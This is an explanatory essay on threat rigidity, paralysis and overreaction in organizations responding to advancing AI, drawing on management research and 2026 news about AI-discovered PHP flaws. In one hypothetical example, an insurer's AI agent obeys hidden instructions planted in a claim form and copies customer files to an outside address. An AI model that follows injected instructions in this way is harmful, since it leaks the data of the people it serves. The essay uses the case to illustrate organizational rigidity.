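# Threat rigidity and paralysis in organizations facing rapidly advancing AI

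## What do threat, rigidity, paralysis and overreaction mean here?

Threat rigidity is the tendency of people, groups and organizations under threat to take in less information, centralize control and repeat familiar responses. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed the idea in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), and management researchers have since used it to explain why firms in trouble often do more of what they already do. Related research examines people who stop trying and leaders who act in haste. This work now also applies to rapid progress in AI, because companies and governments have to respond to dangers that change from month to month, often before anyone knows which are serious.

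On 21 October 2026, governments and other organizations in Europe and the US took websites offline after AI agents helped uncover flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, according to AsiaOne's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (2026). Other defenders that month had more alarms than they could sort. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reported that a team at the security firm Armadin spent days going through hundreds of purported exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), many of which did not work. It may well be wrong to call the first group panicked or the second paralyzed.

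### The terms

A threat is a situation that people see as negative, likely to bring loss and largely outside their control. Amabile and Conti (1999), who studied an organization that was cutting its staff, restated the 1981 definition as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive impending harm to their vital interests. Both definitions depend on perception. A tenant who hears that the landlord may sell the building faces a threat whether or not a sale is coming, while a neighbour who hopes for a payment to move out may welcome the same rumour.

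Perceived control is the belief that one's own actions can change the outcome. A driver on an icy road usually feels calmer than the passenger, though a crash would hurt both. The belief can be mistaken. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket when they had picked the number themselves. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) discusses this result as a possible sign that people treat luck as a personal skill. The opposite mistake, feeling helpless when something would work, matters more for organizations facing AI.

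Threat rigidity is when a threatened organization takes in less information, moves control to the top and falls back on habit. For example, a restaurant owner who is losing customers to a new place across the street might stop asking diners what they want, take over the ordering from the cook and push the old menu harder.

Paralysis is the failure to choose or act although useful action is available. A family with a leaking roof is paralyzed if it collects quotes from roofers and accepts none of them while the rain comes in. If its roofer cannot come before Thursday, the family is only waiting. Overload is a different problem with different remedies. The Armadin team, for example, worked flat out and had too much to do. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) describes something closer to paralysis. Executives with new budgets and the support of their boards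 were still debating whether to spend on attack simulation, penetration testing (hiring people to break in), bug bounties or the hunt for flaws. Such debate becomes paralysis if the money sits unused while a decent option is available. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that the basics of detecting and responding to attacks were such an option.

Writers often don't distinguish paralysis from rigidity. In *Thriving on adversity*, a study of firms in crisis that included a school adjusting to the pandemic, managers who felt they had too little time or predictability became "paralyzed" and stubbornly pursued their established methods. Rigidity is the better word, because those managers were still acting, but in the old way.

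Overreaction is a response whose drawbacks outweigh its expected benefits, given what was known at the time. For example, someone overreacts if they throw out everything in the fridge because one carton of milk has gone sour.

Framing means describing the same facts so that one aspect stands out, such as loss or gain, control or inevitability. A surgeon can tell a patient that 92 of 100 people survive an operation or that 8 of 100 die. The PHP flaws could also be framed either way. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, led a coalition of researchers and security providers that helped PHP's maintainers deal with the flaws. It stressed that AI appeared to have found them before any attacker did. The headline over the report by Eadicicco and Ziady (2026), in *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*, emphasized a flaw affecting "70% of the internet". That headline went beyond framing and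 overstated the flaw's reach. About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, and a security researcher quoted by AsiaOne pointed out that not all of them were vulnerable.

### Telling rigidity from caution

A rigid organization and a careful one can look the same from outside, because both may slow down, add approvals and stick with methods they trust. A response is rigid when the organization dropped other options without examining them and new information would not change its course.

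A company's ban on staff use of AI tools can be cautious or rigid, depending on why managers adopted it and whether they are willing to reconsider it. The ban is cautious, even if it turns out to be too strict, if managers considered narrower rules, such as allowing the tools for public documents only, found that they could not enforce them yet, and set a date to look again. It is rigid if they banned the tools because they had once banned online file storage, and kept the ban after their own security staff showed them a safe way to lift it.

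Both conditions are needed. Suppose an engineer unplugs a server in the first minute of an attack, before examining anything, and reconsiders an hour later when the logs come in. She has only acted quickly. A board that weighs five options and then refuses to revisit its choice is stubborn, but not because its view has narrowed.

The second condition is hard to check because nobody can observe what an organization would have done with information it never received. It is best judged in cases where contrary information did arrive and an observer can see what happened next. In other cases, calling the organization rigid is a guess. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues, without checking this condition, that organizations "instinctively tighten their grip" as uncertainty rises, and that more oversight, approvals and governance slow adaptation. That may often be true, but a careful company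 that had looked at the alternatives could equally choose to require extra approvals for software that can act on its own. The number of approvals does not show whether they reflect rigidity or a careful choice.

Calling a response rigid also doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Staw and colleagues held that falling back on a proven response may be right when conditions change gradually, but makes the threat worse when change is radical and old lessons no longer apply. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review written for emergency managers, similarly concludes that learned responses sometimes work but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat. Whether AI is that kind of threat probably depends on the task. For example, installing security updates is an old routine that still works, but doing it at the old speed may not be good enough.

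### Telling an overreaction from a bet that lost

A decision under uncertainty is like a bet, and the fair way to judge it is by the stakes and the odds at the time. Decision analysts regard this as elementary, but most other people find it hard to apply.

Baron and Hershey used a set of medical stories to show how hard it is to judge a decision apart from its outcome. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop work because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. On these figures the operation looks like a good bet. Even if the longer life expectancy applies only to survivors, it gives him an average of 0.92 × 15, or 13.8, more years, against 10 without it, and it also relieves his pain. The researchers asked 20 students to rate the physician's decision from 3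 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had made the same decision with the same information. Across all the matched pairs of stories, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a story. They found a larger gap, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

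So a response to an AI danger is an overreaction only if it was a bad bet given what was known at the time, whatever happened afterwards. Suppose that a day offline costs a company $20,000 and a break-in would cost it $2 million. Closing the site for a day is worth it if that lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. If the company can install the fix within minutes, closing adds almost no protection. The FBI's advice on PHP followed this logic, since it recommended going offline only to operators who could not update at once. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The response could also have been a sensible precaution against a danger that happened not to strike, and counting the victims would not distinguish this from hysteria.

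The standard needs two refinements. One is to count as known whatever an organization could have found out in the time it had. This is fairer than counting only the facts it had in mind, because threatened organizations take in less information, and their rigidity would then excuse their mistakes. Outcomes also have a limited use, since Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be reasonable evidence of what a decision maker knew when the judge cannot see that directly. Outsiders seldom know what information an AI company's managers had, so an accident is a fair reason to start asking. Once those facts are established, the accident should not affect how the decision is judged.

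The other refinement is to count the costs and benefits for everyone who bears the consequences, not only for the decision-maker. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, an article on public policy, defines overreaction as a policy that imposes costs on society without offsetting benefits, where both may be real or only perceived. Because this definition judges a policy by its results, it would also include a prudent rule that had bad luck, which the before-the-fact standard excludes. But the article usefully adds that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose, to pander to public opinion or to appear well informed. A harsh rule can be a good bet for a minister but a bad one for the country, so if only the minister's costs and benefits counted, deliberate overreaction would never qualify as overreaction.

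### Security teams, AI companies and regulators

Security teams defend an organization's computers, either as its employees or as staff of a firm it hires. They fear attacks, and they fear having missed the one real warning among hundreds. Troy Bettencourt, who leads incident response at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Sabin that his staff were exhausted and also afraid that AI tools meant to reduce their workload would take their jobs.

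Companies that build the most capable AI models fear rivals, accidents and loss of control over AI, meaning systems that act in ways people can no longer stop or correct. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 about misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism and about swarms of AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026). These fears conflict because slowing down to prevent an accident gives a rival time to catch up, and a company that believes its rivals are careless may think it is safer to move fast itself. Also in September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). Such legislation would in principle ease the conflict, because it would bind competitors too.

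Regulators, here including legislators, fear an accident on their watch. They can act too slowly before a disaster or be too strict when none comes. In September 2026 the pressure was mostly for stricter rules. *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology* (Higgins, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly left Anthropic, warning that the company was careless with dangerous models, and how politicians in Washington were moving to restrain AI companies as public alarm grew.

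Blame plays a part in all three. Marx-Fleck et al. describe defensive decision making, in which people choose the option that best protects themselves over the one that is best for the organization, as widespread at work. The bias toward judging decisions by their outcomes helps explain why people benefit from doing this. If colleagues and courts will punish bad luck as though it were bad judgment, a manager is safer choosing whatever will look defensible afterwards. For example, closing a website on the FBI's advice is much easier to defend than keeping it open after a careful calculation that goes wrong.

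These organizations feel overwhelmed partly because warnings now arrive faster than people can check them. Some of the flaws behind the October alarm had existed for more than a decade, but the ability to find them and turn them into working attacks has improved. OpenAI expects such discoveries to increase sharply within months. Managers outside the security department feel overwhelmed too. *Companies going all in on AI could see their strategy backfire* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a third-quarter risk report by the advisory firm Gartner, in which four of the top five risks concerned AI. The risk of getting the company's own AI strategy wrong ranked third. A manager can therefore see a threat both in moving too slowly and in moving too fast.

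### How far the theories reach

None of the main theories grew out of work on AI. Staw and colleagues based their argument on earlier studies and collected no new data. Their evidence on individuals came largely from stress experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, and their evidence on organizations from crises and cutbacks. They proposed, with good arguments, that the same pattern holds for a person, a group and a whole organization, but conceded that the studies they combined did not all use "threat" or "control" in the same sense.

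DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and found that, after four decades of use, threat rigidity theory was popular but still loosely applied, and its assumptions were often neglected. They list advancing technologies among the threats that organizations now face, and they ask researchers to work out which kinds of threat produce rigid responses. Until someone does, the claim that AI makes a particular company or agency rigid is an inference from other crises. The inference may be good, and news reports can make it more or less plausible, but they don't measure how an organization made its decisions.

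*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) measures how threatened individual employees feel by AI and relates this to whether, and how deeply, they use AI tools at work. The data are self-reported and the links are associations, so they cannot show that feeling threatened causes anyone to use the tools less. An employee's decision whether to try a chatbot also differs from a regulator's decision whether to restrict one.

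## How does a threat make an organization rigid?

In Staw and colleagues' model of threat rigidity, a threatened organization takes in less information and moves control to the top. Each change makes it more likely to repeat whatever it has practised most, which psychologists call its dominant response.

Less information makes an organization rigid because people miss facts that would show how the present case differs from earlier ones, and they fill the gaps with what happened last time. Tighter control does so because fewer people can suggest alternatives. A manager who asks twelve colleagues what to do about a lost client may hear four ideas, while one who decides alone usually has a single idea, probably the one that worked before. The two changes can also reinforce each other, since a manager who consults nobody hears less bad news about the plan.

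The outcome looks similar in single people, groups and whole organizations, but the causes differ.

### Individuals

In individuals, stress causes rigidity. A frightened person focuses on the danger and the few things that seem connected to it, and tends to do what they have done most often. When smoke fills a flat, a tenant may run for the front door, which they use every day, and pass a fire escape they have never used. The front door is usually a good choice, but not if the fire is on the stairs.

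People differ in whether they experience a difficult situation as a threat. De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers (2012), in *Coping with intragroup conflict*, studied disagreements within decision-making groups. They distinguished a threat state from a challenge state, in which people feel able to meet the demands on them, and in one study used cardiovascular measurements to tell the two apart. They found a consistent link between threat and rigidity, so the same argument in a meeting could make one person hold to their position and leave another open to persuasion.

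Stress can also lead people to choose before they have looked at all their options. This is a different failure from rigidity, because a hasty choice can be unfamiliar.

### Groups

When a group blames an outsider for the threat and believes it can win, its members draw together and support their leader. They also press each other to agree, and they ignore or play down unusual suggestions. Most of this feels to them like loyalty, which makes it hard to notice.

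*Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) describes a well-known example of deference in an emergency. Airline captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. First officers may defer on routine flights too, so this result alone doesn't show that the emergency caused their deference.

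Staw and colleagues also used threat to reinterpret groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's idea that close-knit groups make bad decisions because members value agreement over doubt. Janis based the idea on historical fiascoes such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Staw and colleagues noted that all of his cases involved an external threat, and cited an experiment in which greater cohesion did not make decisions worse. The threat, rather than the group's cohesion, may have led to the bad decisions.

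Staw and colleagues predicted the reverse if members think that the group itself caused the problem, or expect to lose. They expected the group to become less cohesive, members to dissent openly, the leader's position to weaken and control to loosen. Later writers often leave out this half of the group argument. A security team that believes a foreign intelligence service broke in will probably rally behind its head. If the intruders came through a server that the head forgot to update, the team may well start questioning her judgment.

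The same distinction could matter in AI companies. Employees who think the main danger is a careless rival have a reason to unite, while those who think it is their own company's product have a reason to object or leave. Jacob Coxon's public departure from Anthropic fits this pattern, but one resignation is weak evidence for it.

### Organizations

In a crisis, senior managers receive more messages than they can read, so they rely on a few trusted channels and on what they already know. They take over decisions they used to delegate, and they add formal rules to control people they have no time to supervise. They also cut costs and require approval for small purchases, because a threat of loss makes them want to conserve what they have.

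Centralizing makes sense because, as Driskell and Salas explain, it gives responsibility to the people closest to the organization's values and goals. A threat is less certain to lead to cost cutting, because Clark Gilbert found that newspapers threatened by the internet spent more on it but kept their old ways of working.

A military case shows both changes. Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, describes an ambush in Iraq in which a company's commanders mistook a large attack for a small hit-and-run. They interpreted conflicting reports to fit their first guess and ordered a reaction force to drive straight into the ambush. They also turned down valuable help from their battalion, which Kamphuis attributes to a drive to stay in control. Kamphuis chose the case to illustrate the theory, so it does not test whether the theory is correct.

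Kamphuis also argued that centralizing under threat can do the most harm in organizations that normally spread decisions widely. Authority passes to people who lack the knowledge to use it, and the result can be worse than if those people had always been in charge. AI companies are probably exposed to this, because research staff, rather than executives, hold much of the knowledge about their models.

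Evidence about how frightened people behave doesn't automatically support claims about threatened companies. A company can become rigid while everyone in it is calm, for example because its crisis plan sends every decision to a committee of three.

### When rigidity helps and when it harms

Staw and colleagues argued that concentrating everyone on a practised response makes an organization more likely to survive a threat that the response suits, but more likely to fail if the response is wrong for the threat.

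In a hypothetical example, forty employees of an insurance company type their passwords into a fake login page. The company's six-person security team has dealt with three such attacks in the past year. Its head cancels the day's meetings, makes every decision herself and has the others follow the checklist by locking the accounts, resetting the passwords and blocking the page. Nobody looks at other alerts or proposes a different approach. The attack is over by lunch, and discussing alternatives would only have given the thieves more time.

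A few months later the company gives an AI agent access to its email and customer files to process claims. An attacker submits a claim form containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and starts copying customer files to an outside address. The team sees files leaving and concludes that someone has stolen a password again. The head cancels the meetings, makes every decision herself and has everyone reset passwords. The files keep leaving because the agent has its own login, which is not on the checklist. A junior analyst has noticed that each transfer follows the arrival of a claim form, but the meeting where she would have mentioned it has been cancelled, and the head orders a second round of resets.

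Starting with the checklist was a reasonable bet. Suppose it stops 95% of familiar attacks and 10% of new ones, while a slower, more open inquiry stops 80% of familiar attacks and 50% of new ones. The checklist does 15 percentage points better on familiar attacks and 40 worse on new ones, so it is the better choice if the attack has more than about a 73% chance of being familiar. If three in four such alarms at this company turn out to be stolen passwords, she was right to use it first.

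Her mistake was to try a second round of resets without considering what the checklist's failure implied about the attack. If the chance of a familiar attack was 75% at first, it fell to about 14% once the checklist failed, because the checklist rarely fails against familiar attacks and usually fails against new ones.

An experiment on crisis teams supports the distinction between familiar and new threats, at least for the part of the model about control. In *Participative or Directive Leadership Behaviors for Decision-Making in Crisis Management Teams?*, Post, De Smet and colleagues (2022) divided 216 students, most of them from a Belgian military academy, into 72 teams of three. Each team had a fire commander, a police officer and a chemical specialist, and had up to ten minutes to respond to each of four simulated fires. Two fires resembled those in the team's training, and two had new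 features, such as a missing resource or far more chemicals than usual. The researchers trained half of the commanders to give directions and half to ask for opinions.

The researchers' estimates imply that, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, directive commanders scored about 14 points higher than participative ones in familiar fires and about 10 points lower in unfamiliar ones. Directive commanders were also faster in familiar fires, but the difference in speed in unfamiliar fires was not statistically significant.

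This study has two weaknesses as evidence about rigidity. The researchers did not vary how threatened the teams felt, so the study tests whether tight control suits familiar problems, not whether threat leads to tighter control. Also, trained observers rated the participative commanders as more participative, but the team members did not notice a difference.

A team also has to recognize whether its situation is familiar or new. Post and colleagues note that people tend to think a situation is more familiar than it is, and may realize too late that they have applied a routine to something new. A threatened team makes this judgment while taking in less information than usual.

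### What the experiments found

Staw and colleagues had collected no data of their own, so other researchers had to test whether a single threat produces both changes in the same people.

In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested the threat-rigidity model with groups that managed a company in a simulation called Tycoon. Groups under threat took in less information, as predicted, but control did not tighten. Researchers still cite the study mainly for its finding about information.

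The strongest support for both halves comes from an experiment by Kamphuis, in which 26 teams of three civilians planned the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, one handled logistics and the third led. The teams worked in a climate chamber, and 13 of them expected the oxygen level to fall during the task, as it would at high altitude. A physician had told them this might cause headaches, vomiting or fainting. The oxygen level never changed, so the two sets of teams differed only in whether they expected harm.

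The threatened teams opened fewer of the messages that held relevant but less obvious information, and reported having less of an overview. Their leaders exerted more control and invited less participation, according to questionnaires, and members deliberated less in their emails. The teams also coordinated less well and made more errors in the plan. The difference in errors was about two standard deviations, so a typical threatened team made more errors than roughly 98% of unthreatened teams would.

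The estimates are rough because each group had only 13 teams. Kamphuis used one-sided tests, which are defensible when a theory predicts the direction of an effect, but three of the eight differences would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. One of them is the number of messages opened, the only direct record of what information the teams looked at. The evidence on leaders' control and on errors is stronger.

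Driskell and Salas found something different when they tested the half of the theory about control. They told 78 male students at a US Navy technical school that each would work with a partner shown on a video screen. Some saw a lieutenant, who outranked them, and others saw a seaman, whom they outranked. Half of the students expected the experimenters to release tear gas into the room during the task. These students were also told that only their own final score would count for the team, which added responsibility to the threat.

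On each of 25 trials the student judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw the partner's answer and then gave a final answer. The patterns offered no real basis for choosing, and the experimenters made the partner disagree most of the time. If stress centralizes authority, lower-ranking students should defer to their partners more often under stress, and higher-ranking students less often.

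Students of both ranks gave way more often under stress. Lower-ranking students kept their own answer in 57% of disagreements when calm and 41% under stress. Higher-ranking students kept theirs in 73% when calm and about 60% under stress. Rank still mattered, but stress had a similar effect on both groups.

Older studies that Driskell and Salas reviewed are divided in the same way. Hamblin (1958) found that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily under stress. Torrance (1967) also saw members of military teams defer more, but their leaders felt a stronger need to ask others for their judgment. In Lanzetta's experiment (1955), groups of four under stress asked for each other's opinions more and competed less for leadership.

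Driskell and Salas suggested that size might explain the conflict. The leader of a small team has nobody else to learn from, while the head of a large organization can retreat to a few trusted advisers. But the leaders in Kamphuis's experiment also had only two colleagues, and they tightened control. The time it takes to get advice may be a better explanation. In the Navy experiment the partner's answer appeared automatically, whereas Kamphuis's leaders had to spend time asking and listening while messages arrived. Leaders under threat may accept advice they get instantly but stop seeking advice that takes time. No experiment described here tested this, but it would explain why a security chief might follow an analyst's one-line recommendation on a screen and still cancel the meeting.

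The two experiments also measured different things. A student who accepts a partner's answer about a checkerboard is not leading anyone. He may only be unsure of himself or glad to share the blame, a motive that Driskell and Salas considered. A leader could take more advice under stress and still make more of the decisions.

The link between cohesion and bad decisions is more complicated than the group argument implies. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) gave 60 groups of three students a problem about an assembly line on which one ageing worker could not keep up. To make some groups cohesive, they gave them a shared name and had them list what they had in common. They threatened some groups by filming the discussion and saying they would show the tapes of badly functioning groups in training courses.

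The researchers scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Groups that did the cohesion exercise averaged 2.39 under threat and 3.4 without it. Groups that skipped the exercise averaged 3.87 under threat, the best result, and 2.32 without it. Threat went with worse decisions only in the cohesive groups. It made no measurable difference to how many alternatives the groups listed, how many facts they remembered or how much more information they wanted, which counts against the claim that threat restricts how groups use information.

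However, the threat may have been too weak to test the model. The threatened groups without the cohesion exercise reported feeling no more threatened than the groups without a camera. The threat was also one of embarrassment. In a later experiment by the same researchers, groups that were both threatened and cohesive did better when they had an excuse for performing poorly. This suggests the groups wanted to protect their image, which is a different mechanism from narrowed attention.

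*Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* tracked groups over time in a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Problem solving got worse when members' sense of threat rose sharply, whether cohesion was rising or stable. This fits Staw and colleagues' suspicion that threat matters more than cohesion, although groups with high and rising cohesion also got worse at problem solving when threat rose little.

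Training can protect teams from some effects of threat. In a second experiment, Kamphuis gave 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets a similar evacuation task. Some teams received training that explained each role and had the members discuss who knew what. Threat damaged coordination, mutual monitoring and awareness of who knew what only in the untrained teams. The results did not cover the other half of the problem, how much control the leaders took, so the training may not have changed that.

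Hardly any of this evidence bears directly on the last step of the model, the return to a practised response. Kamphuis counted errors, but a team can make errors while trying something new. To show that threat sends people back to habit, researchers have to teach them a habit, threaten them and then give them a problem that the habit doesn't solve. Post and colleagues taught people a habit and gave them such a problem, but didn't threaten them.

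### How researchers have used the theory

The experiments also measured teams over minutes or hours, while most writing about threat rigidity concerns firms over months or years. In the doctoral dissertation *Threat Rigidity*, Martins (2017) called the theory one of the most cited in strategy research, but noted that very few papers had tried to test it and that their results were mixed.

Researchers have applied the theory so loosely that a paper citing the 1981 article may not have tested what the article proposed. DeBode and colleagues documented this loose use in a 2025 review for the *Journal of Management* and also concluded that researchers had done little to develop the theory.

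Later writers have sometimes used the theory loosely. Martins's summary gives rigidity only negative results for an organization, although Staw and colleagues thought it could be the right response to gradual change. In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues applied the theory to Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010 and whose internal stress was often positive. Rapid growth can strain a company, but it is not a threat in the original sense unless people expect harm from it. Amabile and Conti stayed closer to that sense when they used the theory to explain how layoffs might change a workplace, because people in a shrinking organization expect harm.

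Defining the terms this loosely makes the theory hard to refute. If any pressure counts as a threat and any unwelcome decision counts as rigidity, almost every struggling company confirms it. A firm that centralizes can be called rigid, while a firm that gives its divisions more autonomy can be said to have done so because its managers blamed the firm itself for the threat. The second explanation is legitimate only if someone established what the managers blamed before looking at what they did.

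DeBode and colleagues call for studies that identify when the theory holds and follow its effects over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. Martins used a statistical model of questionnaire answers and found that threat rigidity affects market orientation, meaning how closely a firm follows its customers and competitors. But a firm that has stopped listening to its customers may get into trouble for that reason and tighten control afterwards. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording who made decisions, and what information reached them, before and after the threat appeared.

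## When does a threat make an organization change instead?

Some researchers have found that threat stops organizations from changing, and others have found that organizations change only once they feel threatened. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, described this disagreement for firms that perform below their own targets. One line of theory predicts that such firms will take more risks to get back on target, and another predicts that they will take fewer. Audia and Greve thought the answer depends mainly on how decision makers perceive the poor results. They studied shipbuilders' decisions to expand their factories and considered firm size, which plausibly affects that perception because a bad year that a large shipyard can make up later could put a small one out of business.

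Alarming warnings about AI should help if threat gets organizations to change, but they could backfire if it makes organizations rigid. Much of the disagreement over which happens goes away when researchers ask separately how much an organization expects to lose and how much control its managers think they have. It also helps to distinguish spending money on a problem from working on it in a new way.

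### Why people facing losses take risks

The prediction that threatened organizations take more risk comes mainly from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, usually what they have now or expected to have. Losing $100 feels worse than losing $50, but not twice as bad. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

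In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman quantified these ideas using choices that 25 graduate students made between money gambles. For the typical student, a gain of x had a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x had a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

Suppose that a company will lose $50 million if it carries on as it is. It could instead try a plan that has an even chance of avoiding the loss altogether and an even chance of losing $100 million. The plan also loses $50 million on average. The value of each option, counting in millions, is:

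- Carry on: 50^0.88 is about 31.3, so the sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 31.3, or about −70.
- Try the plan: 100^0.88 is about 57.5, so losing 100 has a value of about −129. An even chance of it has a value of about −65.

The formula favours the plan because −65 is better than −70. With gains, it favours the safe option, because a sure gain of 50 has a value of about 31 and an even chance of gaining 100 has a value of about 29.

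A manager with these values would still choose the plan if the chance of losing $100 million were 54%, even though its average loss would then be $54 million. If money is all that matters, that choice is an overreaction, because the manager could have calculated beforehand that the plan was the worse bet.

The loss weight of 2.25 does not affect this choice, because it multiplies both options equally. The manager gambles because the second 50 hurts less than the first. The loss weight makes people cautious when a choice mixes gains with losses. Suppose that the managers have got used to the $50 million loss and now measure gains and losses from there. Carrying on has a value of zero. The plan offers an even chance of gaining 50, with a value of about 31, or losing another 50, with a value of about −70. Its overall value is about −20, so they turn it down, even though the plan and its odds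 have not changed. On this theory, managers take more risks while they still feel a loss than after they have got used to it.

Loss aversion could also make staff more willing to accept change in a crisis. Suppose an employee dislikes learning a new way of working as much as a pay cut of $10 a day. In a good year, the company would have to raise pay by about $25 a day to make up for it, because people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the company is close to bankruptcy and would otherwise cut pay by $10 a day, it only has to cancel the cut, because the employee is then trading one loss for an equal one.

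Prospect theory also holds that people give small chances too much weight, which the calculations above leave out. This can reverse the prediction for rare disasters. Most people who insure a house accept a small sure loss rather than gamble on a large, unlikely one. A company that considers a catastrophic AI accident possible but unlikely may be more like the person buying insurance than like the manager in the example.

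Seo et al. (2010) describe the effect of loss and gain framing as widely accepted and list many studies that support it in firms' choices. But a risky choice can still be rigid, as when a manager facing a loss puts more money into a failing product instead of changing course.

### Losing resources and losing control

Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson (1987) defined a threat as a situation in which loss is likely and people have little control. They defined an opportunity as a positive situation in which gain is likely and people have a fair amount of control. In a follow-up, *Discerning threats and opportunities* (Jackson and Dutton, 1988), they identified the characteristics that managers associate with each concept, then showed in an experiment that these characteristics lead people to see an issue as one or the other.

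A definition that combines loss and lack of control fits the typical threat, but it hides cases in which people face only one of them. An airline that knows fuel will cost 20% more next year expects a loss but knows its choices. A charity whose main donor promises the same money but now wants to approve every project has lost control but no money.

George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, used this difference to reconcile prospect theory with threat rigidity. Experiments on prospect theory concern the loss of something countable, usually money or lives. Staw and colleagues built the threat-rigidity model from crises that organizations could not control. So a likely loss of resources should make an organization search more widely and take risks, while a loss of control should make it fall back on what it knows.

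Surveys of managers partly support the separation, because managers distinguish the two perceptions even though they often go together. George and colleagues report that the perceptions correlate at between 0.50 and 0.56, so how much managers expect to lose accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the differences in how much control they think they have.

Research that James March and Zur Shapira published in 1987 shows how one person can hold both attitudes. The managers they interviewed agreed that missing a target justifies taking more risk, as prospect theory predicts. They also thought risk was more justified when the firm had enough assets that they did not fear losing control of its future. Without that control, they said, taking a risk was more like gambling.

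People also become cautious when they doubt their control over themselves. George and colleagues mention savers who use Christmas club accounts, which pay little or no interest, because they do not trust themselves to leave the money alone. People become less cautious when they feel in control, even if the feeling is mistaken. For example, some firms make overly optimistic forecasts after spending heavily on resources they assume will make them more capable.

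George and colleagues treated copying respected organizations in the same field as safe and departing from their practices as risky. They predicted that an organization would depart from accepted practice if it might lose resources and copy others if it might gain them. They predicted the reverse for control, so an organization about to lose control would copy others and one about to gain it would try something new.

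They illustrated each prediction with a published case. When Wisconsin reduced its share of funding for the state university system, the universities began using written narratives to argue for their budgets, a large departure from earlier practice. Activist organizations at risk of losing control to their many constituents adopted the structures those constituents expected. American cities that stood to gain legitimacy, and the resources that came with it, copied the civil service reforms of more established cities. When markets replaced regulation as the guiding idea in finance, new professional associations formed to claim a say in governing the field.

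George and colleagues chose these examples because they fit the theory, so the examples do not test it. Their measure of risk is also a problem. One of their examples of falling back on the familiar is a group of firms in Eastern and Central Europe that copied Western ways of organizing after communism. Copying was safe in the sense that other firms had already done it, but it meant abandoning how these firms had always worked. Threat rigidity, as Staw and colleagues described it, would have meant keeping the old ways. An organization that copies a competitor's AI policy may likewise be changing a great deal, and whether that is good depends on the policy.

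George and colleagues also left out organizations that do nothing. One of their reasons was that inaction can have causes unrelated to threat. Leaving these organizations out makes sense for testing their theory, but it means their predictions do not cover paralysis.

Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) tested the separation between loss and control directly in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*. They distinguished threats of loss, which prospect theory concerns, from threats to control, which threat rigidity concerns. Threats had the effects that earlier work had predicted, but some of these effects depended on the organization's characteristics, so two firms facing the same threat need not respond alike. Opportunities did not have the predicted effects, so the predictions about gains have weaker support. Seo et al. fairly count this study as support for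 loss framing, but it equally supports the idea that loss of control works differently.

When a danger threatens both resources and control, or when managers cannot classify it, George and colleagues expected organizations to respond in two ways at once, with one action suited to each interpretation. Their example is Sun Microsystems, which created the programming language Java. Sun took the risk of working with other software companies to make Java a common standard, but it also offered products that competed with theirs, and it lost credibility with its partners. George and colleagues suggest that an organization can avoid this by keeping the two responses separate. Sun could have encouraged cooperation in public while using contracts to protect its own sales.

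Another difference between the theories is that people in the usual prospect theory experiment know the chance of each outcome, while nobody does in the crises that threat rigidity theory is based on. George and colleagues add that when uncertainty and possible losses are both extreme, even prospect theory predicts something closer to rigidity. Nobody can give reliable odds for many of the AI dangers that worry companies and governments, which suggests that threat rigidity is the better guide to those, though this is an inference. For an ordinary commercial danger, such as losing customers to a competitor with a cheaper AI product, managers can at least estimate the loss, and prospect theory probably applies.

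### Eight newspapers and the internet

In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert showed that the same threat can both prompt change and block it. He studied how eight newspapers responded to the internet, using documents, observations of meetings and 62 interviews.

Gilbert distinguished two ways an organization can fail to adapt. In resource rigidity, it fails to move money, staff and attention to a new problem. In routine rigidity, it fails to change how it works, even after moving those resources.

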